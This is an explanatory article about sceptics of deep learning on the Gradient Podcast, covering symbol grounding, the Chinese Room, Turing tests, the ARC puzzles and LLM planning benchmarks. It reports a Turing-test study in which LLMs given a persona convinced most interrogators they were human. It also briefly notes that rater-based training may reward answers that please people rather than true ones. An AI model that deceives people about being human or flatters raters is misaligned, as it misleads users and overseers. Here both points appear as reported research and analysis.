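# Sceptics of deep learning and AI hype on Daniel Bashir's Gradient Podcast

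## The podcast, its host and its sceptical guests

The Gradient Podcast, which directories list as *The Gradient: Perspectives on AI*, is a series of long interviews with people who research, build, use or write about artificial intelligence. Daniel Bashir conducts most of them. Several of his guests are known for arguing that deep learning, the technology behind the current AI boom, has limits that its admirers overlook, or that it will change the economy more slowly than they expect. Deep learning is the training of neural networks, programs made of many layers of adjustable numbers, on large collections of examples. Its most prominent product is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to be useful. Most of the sceptics' interviews date from the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the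 chatbot that made LLMs famous, on 30 November 2022.

The Gradient began as an online magazine, and its team added a newsletter and the podcast about two years later. Bashir said in *The Gradient* in November 2024 that it had existed for about six years. Its volunteers take in a little money through Substack, which carries the newsletter, spend it on subscriptions to tools, and try to pay themselves a bit from what remains. Bashir is the podcast's named author and usual interviewer, though his colleague Andrey Kurenkov hosted at least two episodes in the summer of 2023, on video games and on education.

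In November 2024, Bashir, Kurenkov and their colleague Hugh Zhang announced that the magazine would cut back its editing and stop taking pitches for unwritten articles, because its volunteers were short of time. Bashir admitted that some of them were "running on fumes". The magazine would still consider finished pieces, and the newsletter would continue, with a new section for readers' work. Bashir would continue the podcast at a slower pace and eventually move it away from The Gradient, since its range had outgrown a publication about machine learning. He had already interviewed a historian of the Chinese typewriter, and an interview with a philosopher who thinks consciousness is a basic feature of matter followed a few weeks after the announcement.

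For most of 2024 Bashir published an episode nearly every Thursday. After the announcement of a slower schedule, he published two in December 2024, none for the next eleven months, one in November 2025 and one on 22 January 2026. The January episode, number 144, is a review of the year with the investor Nathan Benaich, and it was still the newest in Bashir's listing on 4 June 2026.

When weighing the sceptics' views, it matters that their interviews took place in the podcast's busy period, before companies released models that work through a problem at length before answering. Benaich and Bashir opened their December 2024 review with one such model, OpenAI's o3, and discussed the subject again a year later, but no leading sceptic returned to the programme to discuss it.

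### Scaling optimism and neurosymbolic AI

Much of what these guests dispute comes down to one expectation, and much of what they recommend comes down to one alternative.

Scaling optimism is the expectation that more computing power, data and training will carry current methods to human-level ability or beyond. For example, a small model might get most three-digit sums wrong, a model ten times larger might get half of them right, and one a hundred times larger might get nearly all of them right. A scaling optimist expects similar improvement on the tasks that the largest model still fails, and would rather pay for a bigger model than look for a new design. A sceptic can accept these figures but object that, while the larger model may have learned how to add, it may instead have absorbed so many worked sums that few others are unfamiliar to it. In that second case, the improvement is weak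 evidence of what scaling will do for tasks that lack so many examples. Scaling optimism is about capability only, and many people who expect scaling to succeed are frightened of the result.

Neurosymbolic AI systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or logical checkers. For example, a couple might ask an LLM for a wedding seating plan in which two cousins sit apart and the grandmother sits near the door. After the LLM writes a plan, a short conventional program checks it against each rule, so the couple don't have to trust the LLM to have followed them all. If the plan breaks any rules, the program lists them and the LLM tries again.

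Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whom Bashir interviewed in May 2023, works on a serious version of this arrangement. Ringer's field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should. The Gradient's outline of the conversation has an entry on neurosymbolic systems and several on Baldur, a project in which LLMs write whole proofs and repair the ones that fail. A proof assistant, a program that follows fixed rules of logic, accepts or rejects each attempt.

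A person can believe in scaling and still attach a checker to a model, so scaling optimists and researchers who favour hybrid systems are not opposite camps. Committed scaling optimists see the checker as a convenience that some later model will not need, while the hybrid researchers tend to think it provides a guarantee that further training would not.

### The sceptical guests

Five episodes carry most of the sceptical case.

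| Guest | Episode | Field | Central doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | 51, December 2022 | Deep-learning software; the measurement of intelligence | Skill at practised tasks is poor evidence that a system can handle new ones |
| Melanie Mitchell | 53, December 2022 | Computer science; abstraction and analogy | AI systems may not form and reuse general concepts as people do |
| Stevan Harnad | 88, August 2023 | Psychology and cognitive science | Words connected only to other words have no meaning for the system that uses them |
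| Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang | 91, September 2023 | Economics journalism; AI engineering | Many separate obstacles stand between capable AI and a transformed economy |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | 110, February 2024 | Automated planning | LLMs cannot reliably make plans, or check them, on their own |

Chollet, Mitchell and Kambhampati doubt that the systems can do certain things, or can do them as generally as people can. Harnad's doubt is about meaning, and Ramani and Wang's is about economic effect. Chess engines show how different these questions are. They beat every human player, but few people believe that they know what a king is, and they have not changed the rate of economic growth.

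So a single piece of evidence will rarely settle the matter for all five. A model solving a kind of puzzle it has never met would be direct evidence against doubts about ability. Harnad could accept the result and still ask whether the symbols in the puzzle meant anything to the machine, and Ramani and Wang could accept it and still ask how many firms had changed the way they work. This sorting does not quite fit Ramani and Wang's episode, though. In The Gradient's outline, about eighteen minutes on technical problems such as robotics and self-driving cars come before the social and economic arguments, so their doubt about the economy rests partly on doubts about ability.

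Other guests pressed on particular points:

- Venkatesh Rao, a writer and consultant with a doctorate in control theory, appeared in March 2024. Bashir's one-line summary of the episode includes "why monolithic scaling will stall".
- David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, appeared in May 2024. He has written against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He also criticises longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.
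- David Pfau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, appeared in July 2024. The outline introduces him as a "critic" and has a stretch of about eight minutes on what current deep learning lacks. Among the links is a post in which Pfau rejects the idea that models can escape a shortage of data by generating their own through self-play.
- Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, appeared in January 2024. His interview covered millenarian thinking about technology, meaning the belief that some invention is about to end history as we know it.

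Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, appeared in a May 2023 episode that The Gradient titled "Against AI Doomerism". He was then on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety. Aaronson objects to confidence that AI will lead to catastrophe, a position compatible with thinking that AI is improving quickly. One entry in the episode's outline concerns how unexpected improvements in AI had changed his mind.

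Three critics a reader might expect were not guests between May 2023 and January 2026, though they or their work came up in other people's episodes. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and probably the best-known public critic of deep learning, wrote an analysis of the image generator DALL-E 2 with Aaronson and Ernest Davis, which Bashir raised with Aaronson. Emily Bender, a linguist, co-wrote the 2021 paper that popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, which the literary scholar Ted Underwood discussed in May 2023. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was the subject of what The Gradient called an "Appreciation Session" during an interview with Divyansh Kaushik, a policy specialist who earned his doctorate there.

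The sceptics are a minority of Bashir's guests. In the same years he also talked to people who detect card fraud, design circuit boards and teach linear algebra, and to others who think advanced AI is both achievable and dangerous.

### How Bashir interviews

The show notes for a typical episode contain a short biography of the guest, a timestamped outline, and a list of links. They suggest that Bashir has read his guest's work, including old papers, and plans to cover much of it. Most episodes last between one and two hours, though the one with the philosopher Pete Wolfendale lasted almost three.

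Some outlines are organised around the guest's papers. The Gradient's notes on Hugo Larochelle, who led Google DeepMind's Montreal team, divide his career into four periods, beginning in 2004, and list papers from each. Thorstad's outline includes the titles of his papers as headings. He and Bashir discussed rationality for more than an hour and a half before turning to the singularity.

Kambhampati's episode, published on 8 February 2024, is a good example of what this does to a sceptical argument. He is a professor at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and he was studying planning decades before LLMs existed. The earliest of the papers that Bashir linked, on modifying and reusing plans, dates from 1990. The conversation lasted just under two hours. It went roughly as follows:

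- After a few minutes on Kambhampati's background, they spent about 25 minutes on explanation: what people want when they ask an AI system to account for itself, and whether it needs symbols to do so.
- They then turned to thought and language, and to the difference between tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, and explicit knowledge.
- At 42 minutes they reached planning as a field of research, including what makes a planning problem hard.
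- Only at 54 minutes 48 seconds does the outline have the entry "LLMs do not perform reasoning". The next entry concerns how one could show it. Together the two take less than five minutes.
- About eight minutes on external verifiers followed. These are separate programs that check a model's answer, as in the seating plan above, so that the model can try again with the errors in front of it.
- The later part covered the representations inside AI systems and the difference between reasoning and retrieval, and closed with about a quarter of an hour on whether AI research has strayed from its roots in engineering.

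Anyone who knows Kambhampati only for saying that LLMs cannot reason would be surprised by how little of the interview is spent on that claim. Before it comes up, listeners hear what planning researchers count as a hard problem, and the proposed remedy follows directly after it. This order is generous to the guest, and it also gives a patient listener some means of judging him.

Bashir also makes room for objections. The Gradient's outline of the Ramani and Wang episode has a section for counterarguments, including the worry that their case proves too much: "how could any innovation have ever happened?" He also brings one guest's arguments to another. In early August 2023 he interviewed the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who has a paper called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Later that month, Harnad commented on the paper's claims on the podcast. Bashir took the other side himself when he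 interviewed Jeremie Harris, who works on AI risk and policy. According to the outline, he "tries to steel man / defend anti-longtermist arguments", which means putting them in their strongest form.

All of this comes from outlines, which are thin evidence of what anybody said. An outline shows that a subject came up, when, and for roughly how long, but not who raised it, what the guest answered or whether either of them conceded anything. It also doesn't reliably convey tone. Ramani and Wang's outline lists "Performance art as a critical bottleneck" among the technical obstacles, followed by "Obligatory Taylor Swift Discourse", and a reader can't tell how much of this was argument and how much was fun. Entries phrased as assertions need the most care, because a line like "LLMs do not perform reasoning" may be Kambhampati's own sentence or Bashir's summary of a longer, more qualified answer.

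The linked papers are a better guide to what a guest believes, because the guest wrote them, but they may not address the question Bashir asked. The Harnad papers linked in the notes to his episode concern categories, dictionaries and the philosopher John Searle. None mentions language models in its title, although the outline shows that LLMs came up repeatedly in the last half-hour. Direct quotations are rare, but The Gradient printed a remark by Rao above the notes to his episode. He said that people slide from using "general" to mean less specialised than an insect to using it to mean godlike, and then "you start thinking of the word 'general' in completely unhinged ways".

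## Whether language models understand what they say

Stevan Harnad was editing the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when the philosopher John Searle submitted the article behind much of this debate. The article, published in 1980, contains a thought experiment known as the Chinese Room. Harnad and Bashir got to the article within eight minutes, according to the outline in *Steven Harnad*, a blog post about the episode.

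In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. Questions written in Chinese come in through a slot. The person finds the matching shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply, and pushes them back. A Chinese speaker outside finds the replies fluent, but the person inside doesn't know what they mean. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding them.

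The argument relies on the fact that a program can run on anything, including a laptop or, very slowly, a person with a pencil. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese when he ran it by hand, but he would know that he didn't. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls this "Searle's Periscope". Normally nobody can look inside another system to see whether it understands, but here Searle can become the system and report back. Critics replied that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole room might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors and still not know any Chinese.

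In 1990 Harnad turned this into what he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more words, never to an object such as an apple. In Harnad's sense, a word is grounded when its user can connect it to the thing it refers to by some means other than more words.

Harnad's version is milder than Searle's, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Searle doubted that any computer program could understand, while Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could come to mean something. As a solution, Harnad proposed joining symbols to neural networks that would learn to recognise objects, an early neurosymbolic design.

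### How few words need grounding

People can talk about things they have never seen or touched. English speakers learned *Schadenfreude* from a definition, "glee at another's misfortune", which worked because they already knew the words in it. Harnad wanted to know how many words a person must learn in some other way before they can learn the rest from definitions. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which Harnad co-wrote and Bashir linked, gives an answer.

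A toy dictionary of six words shows the method. It defines *big* as "large" and *large* as "big", *person* as "human" and *human* as "person", *giant* as "a big person", and *colossus* as "a large giant". A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them, because the definitions all lead back to two circular pairs. A reader who knows *big* and *human* can work out *large* and *person*, then *giant*, then *colossus*. So knowing two words is enough, provided one comes from each pair.

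Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues did the same with four real dictionaries. They first removed every word that wasn't used to define another, such as *colossus*. Other words, such as *giant*, were then no longer used in any remaining definition, so they removed those too, and continued until they could remove no more. They called the remaining words the Kernel and searched it for the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every loop.

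| Dictionary | Word meanings analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are approximate because several days of computing produced only near-smallest sets. The method also ignores grammar and uses only the first meaning of each word. Even so, the proportions are similar across all four dictionaries, between 1% and 2% of the words. Each dictionary has a huge number of such sets, so two people could start from different words and end up with the same vocabulary.

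This is good evidence that a small base of words could in principle support a whole language, but not that the base has to come from the senses and from action. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say they assume that it does, and the counts would be the same if the first thousand words were learned some other way. Harnad's case against LLMs depends much more on this assumption than on the counts.

### Three versions of the Turing test

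Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that people should judge a machine by whether they can tell its conversation from a person's. Harnad distinguishes versions of this test by how much of a person the machine has to match:

- T2 is Turing's original. The machine must be indistinguishable from a person in everything it can do by exchanging text.
- T3 adds a body. A robot must also be able to recognise and handle the things its words refer to, as a person can.
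- T4 requires what goes on inside the robot to be indistinguishable from what goes on in a human brain as well.

Harnad thinks passing T2 isn't enough to show understanding, because Searle, as in his Chinese Room argument, could run a program that passed T2 and understand nothing. But Searle couldn't become a T3 robot by following its program, because recognising an apple and picking it up takes a camera and a hand as well as rules. The Chinese Room argument therefore doesn't apply to T3. This doesn't prove that a T3 robot would understand, and Harnad doesn't claim it would. He thinks understanding a sentence also feels like something, and he admits that nobody can explain how or why any machine or person should feel.

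A listener complained under the blog post that no performance by an LLM could ever change Harnad's mind. A first-person reply, evidently from Harnad, said his mind could be changed empirically, by connecting the LLM to a robot that passes the robotic test, for a lifetime if necessary. This is a real but very demanding test, and text exchanges alone don't count towards it.

T4 has had less attention, but another of Bashir's guests works on a related question. Tal Linzen, a linguist at New York University and Google, compares how language models and people process sentences. Bashir linked to his paper *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. Surprisal is a measure of how unexpected a word is to a language model, so the title means that this measure fails to account for the trouble people have with sentences that mislead them about their grammar. The outline of Linzen's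 October 2023 interview includes the line "How LMs are becoming less and less like humans".

### What happened when a model passed

Cameron Jones and Sean Trott, cognitive scientists who appeared together in episode 112, study understanding through experiments. In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023), they and three colleagues gave short stories to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3. In each story, a character may not know that someone has moved an object. GPT-3 did better than chance at taking the character's beliefs into account, but not as well as the people.

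Jones later ran a version of T2 itself. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be judged the person half the time.

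Some of the LLMs had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't claim to know much. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
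| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people it was up against, and Meta's Llama 3.1 about as often. ELIZA's poor score shows that interrogators weren't simply guessing, although some judged it human because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

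The interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style. A partner's not knowing something was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. They also argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than an actual person. That may be true of a long conversation, but it would be less true of a short one, because a real person can easily lose by sounding stiff and a partner who says five words at a time reveals little.

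Harnad's T2 covers a lifetime of conversation, while the median game here had eight messages, but he hasn't relied on that difference. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he accepts that LLMs pass T2 but says they do so "by cheating", using a superhuman store of text written by people whose own words are grounded. He didn't devise T3 in response to LLMs, since he had defined it by 2008, long before any chatbot could pass T2.

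Harnad admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do. A blogger who heard the interview took from the episode the idea that the interesting question is how LLMs do so much without understanding. Harnad's *Language Writ Large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, offers some hunches. One is that the form of a sentence partly resembles what it describes, and that this resemblance helps a model once it has enough sentences.

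### Can a text-only model refer to the world?

Raphaël Millière, the philosopher whom Bashir interviewed a few weeks before Harnad, and his colleague Dimitri Coelho Mollo draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same resemblance. For example, people usually tell a story in the order it happened, so the order of the words carries information about the order of events. The two philosophers think such traces of the world could help connect a model's internal states to it.

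Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. A very clever octopus that has never seen a coconut taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts replying in place of one of them. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that LLMs often answer such questions plausibly, so the prediction looks wrong. But the octopus could answer perfectly and still not know what a coconut is, so the worry about meaning remains.

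Their own answer concerns reference, the relation that makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing. They think that Harnad's appeal to the senses doesn't explain it. Linking the word *dog* to a stored image of a dog only links one representation to another, and somebody still has to say what makes the image about dogs. They borrow two conditions from philosophers who study how brain states represent things:

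1. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The chain of causes can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, and an LLM gets it from their writing.
2. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. This makes error possible. Smoke can't be mistaken about fire, but a brain cell whose job is to detect edges can fire when there is no edge.

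Ordinary next-word training seems to give a model only the job of predicting text. The further training that turns it into a chatbot is more promising, because people rank its answers partly by whether they are true, which depends on the world. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), concludes that LLMs can meet both conditions without images or a body.

Harnad replied in a blog post called *Vector Grounding?* that the paper, which he says he only skimmed, confuses direct grounding with indirect grounding. He argues that a blind person can learn a good deal about colour from sighted people, but only because the blind person already has words grounded in touch, sound and movement. Someone with no grounded words would get only more words from the conversation, and Harnad would say the same about uranium.

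I think this is a strong reply to the first condition, but it barely addresses the second. Harnad simply says that the right connection to a thing is the ability to recognise and handle it, which is the point in dispute. The second condition also has a weakness that he doesn't mention. People reward answers that look true to them, so training may select states for pleasing raters, and such states don't always track uranium.

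Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a later post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, raised the further objection that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. The two philosophers could accept that the controller represents something, because they say explicitly that a system can have states about the world without having a mind or understanding language. If their argument works, it shows that an LLM's words can be about uranium, but leaves open whether the LLM understands them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that reference is the right kind of grounding to ask about but thinks the problem is unsolved. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand.

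### Models that see and act

Harnad and Bashir also discussed models that work with images and robots. Adding images doesn't settle whether a model understands what it says. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model could learn to predict the recordings perfectly without ever having touched anything, so it would be in much the same position as a model trained only on text.

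Robots are a better test. In their later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Training favours internal states that help the robot to act successfully. If the robot reaches for a cup and misses, the mistake concerns the cup, regardless of what a human rater thinks. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that connecting a language model to a separate robot controller has the same effect, because it wouldn't change the history of the language model's own states.

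Harnad has said that an LLM that was also an autonomous robot would "have a shot at" grounding its words, provided that it came close to human abilities. His dictionary study gives some reason to doubt that proviso. If a thousand or so grounded words can support all the others, a robot that could find and use the things in a kitchen might have most of the grounding it needs long before it could pass for a person. He could reply that T3 is a standard of evidence, and that a robot's words might be grounded before anyone had good reason to believe they were. In that case, failing T3 wouldn't show that a robot's words are meaningless.

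Terry Winograd, the guest in episode 87, developed SHRDLU at MIT in 1968, a program that connected words to objects. It obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block", but the blocks were virtual and Winograd had written the connections himself. His view of language later changed, and in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) he and Fernando Flores argued that people speak largely to make commitments to one another, which a computer can't do because it can't take responsibility for what it says. When an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a refund will arrive by Friday, the customer is trusting the airline, and that would be true even if the chatbot could see and handle objects.

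## Whether language models reason and plan

Chollet, Mitchell and Kambhampati made claims about AI that researchers can test without settling whether AI understands anything, and all three published such tests. Newer models have done very well on most of them, and much of the argument is now about what a high score means.

### Skill that developers can buy

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers learned surprisingly little about human thought. In the 1970s, many people had wrongly expected that playing chess at champion level would require general reasoning. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn many other things. Deep Blue's skill, however, came from its programmers and carried over only to similar board games.

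Chollet thinks developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge of a task into a system or by giving it a huge amount of practice. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, with the right move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough storage, it would play that game very well but be useless at any other. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

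Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher the less prior knowledge and practice it needs to master tasks, and the less those tasks resemble its experience. If two people with the same background become equally good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent, at least at card games.

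He designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Shrunk to a single row, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares, it might look like this:

| | Before | After |
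|---|---|---|
| First example | `R . . . B` | `. . . R B` |
| Second example | `B . . R .` | `B R . . .` |
| Test | `. R . . . . B` | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red three squares to the right", but in the second, red moves two squares to the left. In both, red ends up next to blue, so the answer is `. . . . . R B`. The real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and the solver gets three tries at an exact answer. The puzzles use no language and rely only on ideas that Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

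### What happened to ARC

In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could make much progress on ARC. By September 2026 models were scoring close to the maximum on the first version, according to *PotARCin* (2026). Chollet and colleagues had meanwhile released a harder version. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it, they reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), and the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that figure the same month from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

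The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive, so a solver must discover each small environment's rules by acting in it. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would be better. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

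These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning can't cope with unfamiliar puzzles. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a score doesn't show how much practice or prior knowledge went into it. A company can train a model on as many similar puzzles as it can generate, and a setup adapted for particular models may contain knowledge the engineers worked out themselves.

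*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by cost, and treats this as support for Chollet's framework. But Chollet's main definition counts knowledge and experience, and he mentions computing cost only as a possible addition. A system that is cheap to run may still have had an enormous amount of practice.

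*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the separate problem that ARC may only measure aptitude for ARC-like puzzles. Chollet conceded at the outset that he hadn't established whether ARC scores predict anything else, and that his hopes for the test might turn out as badly as the old hopes for chess.

### Solving a puzzle without the concept

Mitchell began working on analogy as a student of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, using letter puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because they see the last letter moving one place along the alphabet, although "change the last letter to *d*" fits the example just as well. With *iijjkk*, the natural answer is *iijjll*, which requires treating each pair as one letter.

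Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. It builds a description of the letters piece by piece, partly at random, and can replace one description with another that fits better, such as "letter" with "group of letters". The outline in The Gradient's *Melanie Mitchell* (2022) lists nearly four minutes on this work, right after an entry that describes forming and using concepts as one of AI's key problems.

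A program can get a puzzle right without having the concept behind it, so Mitchell tests the same concept many times. In 2023 she and two colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles grouped around 16 concepts such as inside and outside. Someone who has the concept should solve nearly all the puzzles in its group. People did far better than GPT-4. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Mitchell and other colleagues asked newer models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The best models could match people on the grids when given the puzzles as text, but their rules relied on accidental features of the examples more often than people's did.

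A stated rule is imperfect evidence, since people can't always explain how they solved a puzzle either. *PotARCin* proposes testing whether a model can reuse the rule in closely related tasks, which depends less on explanation.

Mitchell still wants more experiments of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, she said she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could get AI this far. She also distinguished performance from competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution performs well until the teacher changes the problem slightly. One AI system did well on questions about scientific diagrams even after researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave enough clues. Mitchell no longer expects to find a single thing called real understanding.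 A chatbot may write a coherent story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it, so she and her colleagues are studying different dimensions of understanding separately.

### Blocks under other names

Kambhampati attributes such failures to what he calls approximate retrieval. An LLM reconstructs something plausible, word by word, from patterns in its training text, rather than returning exactly what was stored, as a database does. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares this with the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions.

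He tests this with planning problems, in which the solver must find a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a given start to a given goal. In the simplest, blocks world, a hand moves one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. Kambhampati and his colleagues also give models a version with misleading names. The left-hand column below shows one of their problems, and the right-hand column shows the same problem with the misleading names.

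| | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue, and yellow is on orange. Blue and orange are on the table. Red and yellow are clear, and the hand is empty. | A craves B, and C craves D. Planet B and planet D. Province A and province C. Harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on red. | D craves A. |
| Plan | Unstack yellow from orange. Put down yellow. Pick up orange. Stack orange on red. | Feast C from D. Succumb C. Attack D. Overcome D from A. |

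The model receives the rules in the same vocabulary. For example, it can attack an object only if there is harmony and the object is both "planet" and "province". The rules contain everything needed to make a plan, and a conventional planning program handles both versions equally well. But the words that would remind someone how people stack things are gone.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, including Kambhampati, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Without a worked example, it solved 210 with ordinary names, one with misleading names and none with random strings as names. With an example to follow, it solved the problem in the table, but took six steps because it moved the red block unnecessarily.

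Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded, but all of those problems used ordinary names. It isn't clear how much of GPT-4's sharp drop in performance was specific to machines without results for people on the renamed version. However, a person could translate the strange words back, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when Kambhampati's group gave it the translation. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording.

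OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to work through a problem at length, did much better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week of its release on PlanBench, their collection of such problems. The model solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random ones. On larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced full plans that couldn't work for another 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

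### Models that rival the planners

Since then the best models have caught up with the conventional programs. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which now includes models from 2026. Some problems involved hundreds of blocks and needed more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The conventional program Scorpion Maidu, which won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes for each problem.

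| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer problems after renaming. It could still have been retrieving if it recognised the original problems, and its written working shows that it often did recognise four of the eight kinds, including blocks world. But it never named the other four kinds, and on those its successes fell by only seven, from 141. So for this model, the prediction that made approximate retrieval such a useful idea in 2023 has largely failed.

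Results for other models are more mixed. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of renamed blocks problems and GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that renaming 40 blocks problems reduced the number of valid plans from an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, from 27 to 16.

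Kambhampati's complaint about how much computing power LLMs need has held up better. In Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, conventional planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the LLMs needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Conventional planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, not just a valid one.

### Proposing and checking

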